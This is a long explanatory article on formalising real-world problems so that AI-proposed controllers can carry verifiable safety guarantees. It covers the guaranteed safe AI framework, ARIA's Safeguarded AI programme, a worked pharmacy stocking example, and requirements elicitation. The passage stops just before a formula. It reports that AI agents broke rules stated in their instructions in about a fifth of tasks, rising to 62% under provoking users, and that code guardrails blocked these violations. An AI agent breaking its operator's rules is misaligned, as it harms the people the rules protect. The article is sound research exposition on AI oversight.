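# Formalising real-world problems so that AI systems can solve them with quantitative guarantees of safety and performance

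## What a formal problem statement contains and what a guarantee means

Formalising a practical problem means restating it in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can check claims about it. Engineers have done this for decades, but the practice has drawn new attention because AI systems can now propose control programs and plans for power grids, medicine supply chains and clinical trials. Mistakes in these areas do serious harm, and the people in charge often cannot tell why the AI system chose as it did. Anyone who wants a numerical bound on the risk of such a proposal must first state mathematically what the bound is about. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives two example rules for electricity grids, that voltage must never fall below some level and that the grid must always hold some number of minutes of backup power. Both rules have to become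 equations before anyone can prove that a control system obeys them.

### The parts and how they fit together

A formal problem statement has three parts. The *model* describes mathematically how the real system behaves and responds to actions. The *specification* is a formula that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour of the modelled system. The *objective* is the quantity, such as cost or delay, to minimise or maximise while satisfying the specification.

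A specification usually needs a model of how the program's outputs affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without one, an engineer can only state conditions on a program's inputs and outputs, such as "Never order more than 50 packs". "Patients get their medicine" is a condition on outcomes, and checking it requires a model of what happens after an order is placed.

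A specification also differs from a requirement, which is a condition that the people who run, use or regulate the system state in ordinary language. Pezze and Young warn in a textbook on software testing that a program can conform to its specification and still not meet its users' real needs. But in many industrial settings, according to the survey *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, "requirement" means the formula itself.

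Three further terms belong to the solution. A *controller* is the rule or program that chooses actions, whether a person wrote it, a computer calculated it or an AI system learned it. A *certificate* is a mathematical object that lets a small program, the *verifier*, check a guarantee without repeating the search behind it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins different colours. If the answer is yes, the colouring itself is the certificate. If the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of links is enough, because colours must alternate along the loop and an odd number of links would force two linked points to share a colour. Either certificate is easy to check, and the user need not know how the program found it. This makes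 certificates attractive for AI, because an opaque system can do the searching and users need to trust only the verifier.

### A hospital pharmacy

Suppose a hospital pharmacy restocks one drug every Monday, and its manager wants the chance of running out in any week to stay at or below 1%. For the model, let D be the number of packs that patients need in a week, and let D follow a Poisson distribution with mean 20. This is the standard distribution for counts of independent events that arrive at a steady average rate:

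P(D = k) = e⁻²⁰ · 20ᵏ / k!

The model also assumes that weeks are independent, the delivery arrives before the first patient, and packs do not expire. The specification is P(D > S) ≤ 0.01, where S is the stock after Monday's delivery. The objective is to make S as small as possible. The controller is a rule to count the packs on the shelf and order enough to bring the total up to S.

With 30 packs the risk P(D > 30) is 1.35%, which breaks the limit. With 31 packs it is 0.81%, which meets it. The risk falls as the stock grows, so any stock below 30 would also break the limit, and 31 is the smallest sufficient stock. The certificate consists of the number 31 and those two sums. The verifier is a few lines of code that add up Poisson terms, and it runs the same check whether 31 came from a pharmacist, a spreadsheet or a language model.

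Small differences in wording change how many packs the pharmacy needs. If "running out" means that the shelf is empty, even when no patient goes without, the formula becomes P(D ≥ S) ≤ 0.01 and the pharmacy needs 32 packs instead of 31. The time span matters more. A weekly risk of 0.81% leaves about a 34% chance of at least one shortage in a year. If the manager had meant a 1% risk per year, the pharmacy would need 38 packs.

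### A correct proof about the wrong demand

Suppose a new clinic opens nearby and true mean demand rises to 25. With 31 packs, the weekly risk is then about 10%, or roughly five shortages a year, and meeting the guarantee would take 37 packs. The proof is still correct, but it assumes Poisson demand with mean 20, and demand no longer follows that distribution. The guarantee can fail even when the mean is right. If illness comes in clusters, so that demand follows a negative binomial distribution with mean 20 and twice the Poisson variance, the risk with 31 packs is nearly 5%.

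Every guarantee in this field is conditional in this way. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) distinguishes the computer, the model and the world. Logic and program proofs cover the link between computer and model, but Smith argued that no theory existed for the link between model and world. His example was the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. A proof that the software matched its design would not have prevented the false alarm.

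The same gap underlies the main objection to ambitious uses of formal proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures make up about 20% of the risk on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson concludes that guarantees about the physical world will at best apply to rough approximations of it, over short periods.

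*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a model need not be exact as long as it is *sound*, meaning that every claim in it is true. The pharmacy can state that mean demand lies between 15 and 25, instead of exactly 20, and have the verifier check the worst case. The answer is then 37 packs, six more than before, and the guarantee still holds with the new clinic. Dickson's objection still applies to the range, which is itself an assumption that a mean of 30 would violate, but a pharmacist can defend a range far more easily than a single value.

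A guarantee's probability can also include the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and each step is a week, the guarantee for a year is about 95%. Someone has to estimate ε, because no proof supplies it, and then watch for signs that the estimate was too low. This can be done with a *runtime monitor*, software that checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold.

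### Guarantees and test results

A guarantee covers every case that the model allows, whereas a test covers only the cases tried. If the pharmacy's stocking rule had a true weekly shortage risk of 5%, it would still have about a 7% chance of going a year without a shortage. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the weekly risk is at most 1%, the pharmacy would need 299 weeks without a shortage, which is almost six years, and demand must not change during that time.

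The difficulty grows with the number of ways a system can fail. Dalrymple describes a grid controller that passed tests for equipment failures in many kinds of weather, but then has to handle a transformer overheating in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar power. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) contrasts the usual evaluation of AI systems, which samples answers to a finite list of questions, with a bound that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise argues that testing alone is not enough for assurance.

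Test results also rest on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's first million trouble-free miles don't justify expecting the same of the next million if human drivers have meanwhile learned to drive more aggressively around such cars. A formal statement makes the assumption an explicit part of the model, where a regulator or a rival can dispute it.

A proof also does not make testing redundant. If the true mean was 25 packs a week, ten weeks of prescription records would average about 25, roughly three and a half standard errors above the assumed 20. Those records would very probably have exposed the pharmacy's error, which checking the arithmetic could not have done.

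### Safety and performance

A safety guarantee bounds how often or how badly the system can violate its specification, and a performance guarantee bounds the objective. In the pharmacy, "31 packs keep the risk below 1%" is a safety guarantee, while "no smaller stock would achieve this" is a performance guarantee. A stock of 60 packs would easily satisfy the specification, but it would tie up money in unused medicine.

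The safety and performance claims can fail separately. If true mean demand is 15, a stock of 31 packs is safer than promised, with a risk of about 0.01%, but the performance claim is false because 25 packs would have been enough. A pessimistic model therefore protects safety but reduces performance. For this reason, designers sometimes split the work between two controllers. Dalrymple proposes a high-performance controller for ordinary conditions and a backup with stronger safety guarantees, which takes over when verification of the first fails.

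One reason to keep the specification separate from the objective, rather than combine them into a single score, is that the specification can be satisfied completely. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this property for safety specifications, so that the pressure to optimise them stops. Once the risk of a shortage is below 1%, the pharmacy's specification offers no reward for reducing the risk further. An objective has no such stopping point, and a powerful search will exploit any flaw in how people have measured it.

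### Origins, and the guaranteed safe AI framework

Several fields developed parts of this scheme independently. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and allocate resources, contributed the objective with constraints and an early form of certificate. Its primal-dual algorithms solve a companion problem alongside the original, and the companion's solution limits how good any answer to the original can be. If the two solutions have the same value, the answer is optimal, so McConnell and colleagues count all such algorithms in combinatorial optimisation as certifying. Control engineering contributed models of machines in motion and specifications of a safe region that a drone or robot must not leave. Software verification, whose principles go back to papers by Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969, contributed the proof that a program meets its specification.

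*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* brought these lines together in 2024. Its seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three core components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They traced the architecture as far back as a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. The lead author now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA that is trying the approach.

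The paper's formal definition has four elements. A policy (a controller, in the terms used here) maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model maps each state and action to a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can express claims like "the mean is between 15 and 25". A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For the pharmacy, the number is the chance of a week without a shortage and the range is 0.99 to 1. The definition covers safety and contains no objective, so an organisation that also cares about cost has to add one.

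The authors also ask that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally decided by collective deliberation. The model should, in their view, cover all future effects relevant to safety and err on the side of caution where feasible.

For each component they set out a scale, ordered by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
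|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI system as interpreter | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by domain experts | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
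| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input in unlimited time |
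| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Unlimited-time coverage plus search through internal states |
| 8 | – | – | As 7, with a known bound on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | – | – | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 5 is the highest level for models because a wrong model cannot invalidate a guarantee that holds in every possible world. The scales are rough in places. For instance, the paper assigns hand-built engineering models to level 4 or 5, although few of them come with a derivation from physics. One system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and less rigorous ones of the people around it.

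The pharmacy's verifier reaches level 10 because anyone can read the proof. The specification reaches only level 3, and so does the model if pharmacists have audited the demand figures. The pharmacy's risk still rose to 10% when demand changed, because a high level in one column does not make up for an error in another.

Researchers and critics dispute how far up the scales large AI systems can go. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but adds that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. One commenter on the reply to critics dismissed the agenda as "vaporware", complaining that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that it is feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to show that it is important. This complaint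 applies less to a controller for one grid or one stockroom, because the modeller can at least list what the model has to include.

Guarantees are harder to give for learned models. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) treats models that are both learned from data and open to formal analysis as a future goal, but cites early results such as learned models whose error researchers can measure.

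## Deciding whether a problem is suitable

The hospital pharmacy is an easy example because demand is a number, the only action is to place an order, and somebody keeps records of both. Many problems lack at least one of these features, and an organisation saves effort by checking for them before it writes any formulas. Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, published seven selection criteria in August 2024, when it invited teams to try its methods in real industries. The criteria describe areas where a demonstration could succeed within the programme's four years. Five mainly concern whether the work is feasible. The other two, a high need for trust and a large value, mostly reflect what ARIA wanted to show.

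### Criteria that bear on feasibility

A problem is *known in principle* if its main difficulties do not include unsolved science. ARIA gives two warning signs: experts share no solid understanding of some substantial part of the system, or nobody can measure it in enough detail. A proof cannot supply a cause that scientists have not found, so the difficulty should come from the number of moving parts or, less preferably, from slow computation. To test this, an organisation can ask several experts to separately draw what affects what, then check whether the drawings agree and whether anyone measures the quantities in them. Railway signalling passes, since engineers agree on how trains brake and sensors report where the trains are. Predicting who will recover from chronic fatigue syndrome shows both warning signs, because researchers dispute the cause and have no agreed laboratory test.

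*Predictable in principle* means that small errors in the starting measurements do not grow enough to make the forecast useless. If such errors double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about twenty days. A problem can be tested by running a simulator many times from starting points that differ by no more than the measurement error, then checking whether the results still distinguish safe choices from unsafe ones. The exact wind speed at one turbine six weeks ahead fails this test, but total demand at a medicine depot passes because individual differences average out. If the depot serves 100 pharmacies like the one above, weekly demand has a mean of 2,000 packs and a standard deviation of about 45, which is 2% of the mean, compared with 22% for a single pharmacy. The averaging works only while the pharmacies' demands are independent,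 and an epidemic would raise them all together.

A *scalable* problem comes in simple and complex versions of the same type. People can check a small version by hand, and solving progressively larger versions shows early on where the computation becomes too slow. If the pharmacy can hold from 0 to 31 packs of a drug, there are 32 possible stock levels for one drug, 1,024 combinations for two, and about 10¹⁵ for ten. A method that lists every combination works for two drugs but is far too slow for ten that share a refrigerator. To test whether a problem is scalable, a team can write down the smallest version that still contains the conflict that makes the real problem hard, solve it, and then add to it. Delivery routing is scalable because planning routes for three vans is the same type of problem as planning them for 300. A decision on whether to merge two particular hospitals is not scalable,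 since leaving out the local politics and staff would make it a different problem. ARIA also wanted this property because it planned to use the teams' simplified problems as benchmarks for the researchers building its tools.

The *bias* criterion requires applicants to have unbiased data, grounds to think that language models will not introduce bias, or a plan to keep bias out of the model. Any bias in the model's numbers carries over to the guarantee, so an organisation should compare what its records measure with what the decision needs. Even the pharmacy's dispensing records understate demand in any week when stock runs out, and a modeller who overlooks this will set the mean too low. Staff can correct this by logging the prescriptions they could not fill. Pump control in a waterworks with calibrated flow meters meets the criterion without correction. A triage system that infers medical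 need from past spending fails unless it corrects for the fact that people who struggled to get care also spent less on it.

Finally, an *existing baseline* is a current way of handling the problem, even a rough or expensive one, whose performance can be measured. Without it, nobody can tell whether a guarantee of 99% would be an improvement. The organisation can use last year's records to calculate what the current method cost and how often it broke the proposed limits. Electricity dispatch meets this criterion because control rooms do it every day, but traffic control for thousands of air taxis over one city doesn't, because nobody runs such a network. Operators can also return to the baseline if the new controller has to be switched off after deployment.

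ARIA's indicators of progress for its pilot teams also work as an early test of these points. The indicators were simplified test problems, access to data, a way to evaluate controllers and a credible path to use. If a team cannot get the data in the first few months, its problem may be unsuitable even if the mathematics is tractable.

### Criteria that reflect the funder's aims

ARIA used *high need for trust* to mean that AI is not currently used in an area because it is unreliable. ARIA wanted to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI, and it could not do so where mainstream AI was already good enough. Other organisations can ask why they have not already automated the task. A guarantee addresses the reason if they fear rare and serious failures, but not if they lack a sensor or an agreement with staff. Control software for medical devices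 meets the criterion, while film recommendations do not, because a bad one wastes only a few minutes of the viewer's time.

The *value* criterion called for a total benefit in the billions of pounds. An applicant could estimate this by multiplying the saving at one site by the number of sites that might adopt the system. Balancing a national grid could pass, but the single pharmacy fails, although it is the easiest problem here to formalise. An organisation with no duty to transform an industry can compare its own costs and benefits instead.

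ARIA considered more than feasibility when it selected problems. Its 2024 call described verified software as "highly suitable" but left it out because the AI community already believed it was possible and valuable. By May 2026 ARIA had made cybersecurity its first focus. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team to test whether formal methods with AI support can make high-assurance cyber defence practical at scale.

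### Kinds of problem

In ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann describes progress along two axes. *Scope* is the kind of system that people can model and verify. It widens from discrete states to continuous quantities, from deterministic to random behaviour, and from exactly known probabilities to probabilities known only to within a range. It also widens from pure software to systems that include hardware, physical motion and learned components. *Scale* is how close the verified product comes to real use. It runs from toy examples and isolated results, through verified components and whole systems, to products that survive maintenance and deliberate attack.

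The kinds of problem in the table run roughly from narrow scope to wide.

| Kind of problem | Examples | What a proof can cover | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with exact rules | Compilers, cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels | Every run of the program | The hardware works and the specification is right |
| Engineered physical systems | Power electronics, medical devices, flight control | Motion, force or voltage within stated tolerances | Sensors, wear and surroundings stay within the tolerances |
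| Logistics and scheduling | Drug supply, train routing, construction projects | Capacity and deadlines for a stated range of demand | Demand, delays and staff behaviour stay in the range |
| Scientific models with disputed causes | Epidemics, climate, the economy | Agreement among the model's parts and assumptions | Which causes are real |
| Open-ended work with people | Chatbots, negotiation, counselling | Limits on particular actions, such as payments | Whether the conversation helps or harms |

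For software, the main obstacle is scale, because the effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this. Verified components have already worked on real machines, such as a crewed helicopter, where DARPA, the American defence research agency, installed them. The components, which included the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by test teams.

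Engineered machines are predictable partly because their designers made them that way. *Action safety* means avoiding collisions and staying within limits on force and joint movement. It is "well-handled by existing methods", according to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, and mostly does not depend on which AI model controls the machine. But it is only one of three senses of "safe" that the post distinguishes for such machines. A robot arm in a cage and a car on a public road may have equally good mechanical models, but the car's designers also have to make assumptions about everyone else on the road.

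Logistics involves little difficult physics, and much of it consists of rules that people made, such as capacities and shift lengths. The uncertainty is in demand and delays, which usually have years of records. A supply chain can therefore be easier to formalise than a single patient, even though it involves thousands of people.

The 2026 thesis puts scientific modelling in a separate category, and Ammann says that the goal there is not certified autonomy. Where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". For an epidemic, a computer might check that the assumed rates of infection and recovery are consistent with each other and that the conclusions follow from them, but it could not certify that closing schools would halve infections. The 2024 call had listed epidemiology, climate prediction and power dispatch as candidate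 areas, although many questions in the first two would fail its own tests of scientific consensus and predictability.

Even proponents exclude most open-ended work with people. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann said the framework is not a route to a verifiably safe chatbot. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper, qualified this with "not yet" and described an "oil spot" strategy, which begins with well-understood areas such as physical infrastructure and spreads outwards as models of neighbouring areas improve.

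### How much simple rules can enforce

Some requirements are exact even when the work involves people. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many safety and security requirements a *symbolic guardrail* could enforce on AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software, for example to cancel a ticket or update a medical record. A symbolic guardrail is ordinary code that blocks an action if it breaks an exact rule. A second AI system that judges the first can make violations rarer, but it cannot rule them out.

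Of the 80 safety benchmarks for agents that the researchers reviewed, only seven stated requirements that code could check. Another 49 gave the agent no safety requirements, 19 gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe", and the other five were unclear. Five of the seven with checkable requirements had rules that applied across all the agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service. A narrow job makes such rules possible, but 20 of the 25 benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs had no general checkable rules.

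The researchers then examined the rules for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). For 88 of these, simple measures were enough, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking where information flows. The table gives results for agents that ran on GPT-5, a model since superseded.

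| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Task success without and with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

The agents broke these rules even though their instructions stated them in full. When simulated users tried to provoke violations in the medical setting, the rate rose to 62%. The guardrails necessarily reduced it to zero, because the code rejects every forbidden action. Success also rose in all three settings, although the gain for the airline agent was too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that this happened because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem, and can then try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong one.

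The 74% comes from three benchmarks, two of which were chosen because their rules were already checkable, so it is not an estimate for organisations in general. For the medical agent, a language model wrote the requirements, and the share fell to 60%. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules also needed clinical facts, such as the right dosage units for each drug, and the researchers had no expert to supply them.

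The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Rewording a rule sometimes makes it enforceable. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code cannot reliably recognise every way of asking, but it can block payments until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". This will frustrate a customer who asks for "my money back", so somebody has to decide whether an enforceable rule is worth that frustration.

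In other cases there was no consistent rule to find. The researchers tried to work out the unstated policy behind a benchmark for sales software. One task required the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer was worth pursuing, while another required it to answer almost the same question. An organisation may find similar contradictions in its own past decisions, and must resolve them before anyone can write a specification.

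### The dispute over modelling the world

Unlike a rule about cancelling tickets, the problems at issue in the dispute over guaranteed safe AI require a theory of how people or bodies behave. Andrew Dickson, who gave the earlier example of the Mars rover, argues that the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will make only harmless products would require predicting what a new virus would do. To predict this precisely, Dickson argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus inside a whole human body over a period of years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in one deliberately simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the data for such a simulation. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the organ, filled 1.4 petabytes.

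Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose moves the problem to the gap between model and reality but doesn't close that gap. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time needed to build such a model asking directly what could go wrong, but still wants formal methods to be among the approaches used and favours using AI to write verified software.

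Proponents reply that answering a safety question rarely requires a full simulation. Ammann, who also wrote *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes comparing each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone, so nobody has to predict the course of an illness. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is too hard for current technology. It covers less than Dickson's question, because DNA could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

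Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, narrows the question further in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This replaces a problem in biology with a far more tractable one about software and tamper-resistant hardware. However, the guarantee would not cover whether the board was right about which sequences are safe.

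Another reply is to shorten the period that the guarantee covers. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. A verifier checks only that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced controller will keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover. This greatly reduces the need for exact starting data and long forecasts. The approach suits a train, which can stop, but not a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

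Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that this is feasible for non-trivial safety properties. Ammann accepts that caution can become useless, and told The Cognitive Revolution that a model of toxicity could always return "uncertain" and so forbid every substance. The pharmacy's range of 15 to 25 for mean demand required only six extra packs. A range of 0 to 200 would almost never be wrong, but it would require more than 230 packs of a drug of which patients usually need 20. An organisation can calculate whether a model of its own problem would be useful, though nobody can settle the question for all problems at once.

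Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if its designers believed their guarantee. The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, so this is a weaker objection to monitoring than to advertising the result as "guaranteed safe" without stating those assumptions.

The two sides disagree about fewer kinds of problem than they appear to. Dickson's examples are engineered viruses, misinformation and other threats that act through human bodies and minds, but Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving the safety of cars and drones through proofs about approximate models. Ammann recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and research processes. She excludes chaotic systems, chatbots and problems that depend on what individuals do, unless there are enough people for individual differences to average out. Dickson's argument is therefore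 strong for open-ended work with people and for much of biology, but weak for software and for logistics with good records. The main disagreement is about machines with well-understood mechanics that work among people in less predictable surroundings, such as cars on public roads.

AI has advanced faster since 2024 than ARIA expected. This progress helps with proofs and with drafting models, but it helps less when a problem needs a measurement that nobody has taken.

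### A checklist

An organisation can answer most of these questions in a few meetings with the people who run the system:

- Can you name an outcome that must never happen, or must stay rare, and would two colleagues agree from the records whether it had happened?
- Do experts who work separately name the same causes, and does someone measure them?
- Does the forecast stay accurate for as long as the decision matters? If not, is there a safe state to return to?
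- Can you solve a small version by hand and then enlarge it?
- Do the records measure what the decision needs, and what do they leave out?
- How well does the present method perform, in numbers?
- If you assume the worst values that you consider plausible, is the resulting plan still affordable?
- Would a mistake be serious or hard to reverse? If not, ordinary testing may be enough, and formalisation may cost more than it saves.

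If experts cannot agree on the causes, or the worst case makes every plan unaffordable, a team can still formalise part of the problem. If an AI system can do harm only through a few exact commands, such as issuing a refund or opening a valve, the team can write rules for those commands and rely on testing and human review for the rest. If the hard part is a judgement that experts already make, they can keep making it while the team formalises what follows, as with the list of approved DNA sequences. If one component is well understood but its surroundings are not, the team can model the component in detail, assume a range of conditions for its surroundings, and check during operation that they stay within that range. In each case, the written guarantee should name what it leaves out, because users will otherwise assume that it covers the whole system.

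## Collecting requirements and writing them as formulas

After choosing a problem, or the part of one it can model, an organisation has to find out what people need the system to do and what it must never do. Some of these requirements are in laws and written procedures. Others are known only to the people who make the daily decisions, who may never have put them into words.

### Asking the people who run the system

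SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics & Supply-chains) is one attempt to collect such knowledge. The software company HASH leads the project with computer scientists at Oxford and describes it in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). According to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, the company held more than a hundred interviews during 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. The company also built a library of supply-chain processes and worked with Oxford and others to translate them into mathematical models.

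The interviews showed why company records are a poor source of requirements. Planning systems store orders, stock levels and delivery dates, but staff combine this information in spreadsheets and settle the hard choices in meetings. They rarely record how they weighed one risk against another, or when they thought they could bend a rule. Planners also correct their software by hand, for instance when its forecasts are always wrong for one market or nobody has yet entered a new tariff. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's founder Dei Vilkinsons says a process that appears to have ten steps may really have 50 steps, 20 branches and several escalation procedures.

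Suppose a planner sent the last 400 packs of a drug to one hospital and none to another, after the second hospital had phoned to say it could borrow from a neighbour. If the records include the shipment but not the call, an AI system trained on them might learn to always give the second hospital the lowest priority.

An expert asked for "the rules" may recite the official procedure. Experts reveal more when asked about particular events, such as when they last overrode the plan and what would have made them leave it alone. A pharmacist might answer that she orders extra before a bank holiday, which exposes an assumption in the earlier pharmacy example that a delivery comes every Monday. If the supplier skips one Monday, 31 packs have to last two weeks, but patients need 40 on average in that time. HASH recommends writing down what triggers each decision, who hands over to whom, which constraints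 apply, who approves the result and what a good result looks like. Simulations also help, because people often find it easier to recognise an unacceptable outcome than to define one.

The interviews should include people affected by the decisions. The software research lab Ink & Switch gives the example of a surge in vaccine demand during a labour shortage, when a choice that seems sensible locally can cause failures several tiers further along the supply chain. HASH interviewed industry professionals, so somebody would still have to ask hospitals and patients which shortages they could tolerate.

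People also use the same word for different things. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's technical head, told ARIA that colleagues could take a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". To a carrier, "delivered on time" may mean that a lorry reached the loading bay by noon, while a hospital may mean that the quality team had released the medicine for use by then. A glossary helps if it ties each term to a quantity, a unit, a place and a time.

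The interview results still have to be written as formulas. HASH lists four safety criteria for a system that would manage temperature-controlled shipments, and each one leaves something undecided.

| Criterion, in brief | What a formula still needs |
|---|---|
| Never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach | An estimate of the risk with and without the action, and a decision on whether a tiny increase is acceptable if the patient gets the drug a day sooner |
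| Never deliver a product that has failed or needs assessment after a breach | A reliable record of each product's status |
| Always detect breaches and respond correctly | A probability, because sensors fail, and a time limit for the response |
| When redirecting products, meet overall business and patient needs | A ranking of destinations, or a number for each need |

Requirements can also contain simpler wording errors. HASH's list of requirements for long-range capacity planning includes "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". A human reader will guess that a "not" is missing, but a program that took it literally would build unnecessary factories.

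### Structured English as a halfway stage

Few of the people who know the requirements can write formal logic, so a common compromise is structured English. Its sentences read almost normally but follow a fixed grammar, which lets a program translate each one into a single formula. NASA's Ames Research Center developed a free program that does this, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). The writer fills in up to six fields: the mode of operation in which the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the word "shall", the timing, and the response. FRET then shows the formula with an explanation and a diagram, and lets the writer try out sequences of events to see which ones break the requirement. *From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2023) describes how CERN, the European particle physics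 laboratory, connected FRET to its own tool for verifying industrial controllers.

In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) tried FRET on ten problems that the aerospace company Lockheed Martin had published to test verification tools. The problems ranged from an aeroplane's autopilot to a small neural network, and came with 74 requirements in plain English, of which the team formalised 69. One of the other five needed a condition to persist for ten seconds, which FRET could not express at the time. Another lay outside the supplied model, and a third was trivial. The last two were so unclear that the team could not interpret them even with a control engineer's help.

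The tool's language therefore caused only one of the five failures, although the team also had to work around the fact that it could not refer to a variable's previous value. The requirements needed seven of FRET's 112 sentence templates, and three-quarters of the requirements used the simplest, "the component shall always satisfy ...". Checking a formula does not always give an answer. The team gave 64 of the formulas to a model checker, a program that examines all of a model's possible behaviours. It proved 23, found violations of 23 and reached no verdict on 18.

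One autopilot requirement, for a mode called "roll hold" that keeps the aircraft banked at a fixed angle, went through four versions. If the aircraft was banked by more than 30 degrees "at the time of roll hold mode engagement", the autopilot had to hold 30 degrees in the same direction. The team's first version applied only when the whole condition changed from false to true, and the second applied for as long as the condition held. The third applied at the first moment of the mode, which matched the English. Model checking then showed that the autopilot model was holding the angle from one time step earlier, and a fourth version that required this passed. The researchers believed the model was at fault. Keeping the fourth version just because it passed would have changed the requirement to fit the error.

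### Voltage within limits

Dalrymple gives two example rules for grids, on minimum voltage and minutes of backup, but leaves the numbers blank. For voltage, British law provides them in *The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002* (2002), which set the supply to homes at 230 volts and allow 10% above and 6% below, a range of 216.2 to 253 volts. The regulations also specify that the voltage is measured between the phase and neutral conductors at the customer's supply terminals. They give no averaging period, so a modeller has to choose one, such as the ten-minute averages in the European standard EN 50160.

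The next step needs *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Its operator G ("globally") means that whatever follows is true now and at every later moment. If V is the voltage, "keep voltage within limits" becomes:

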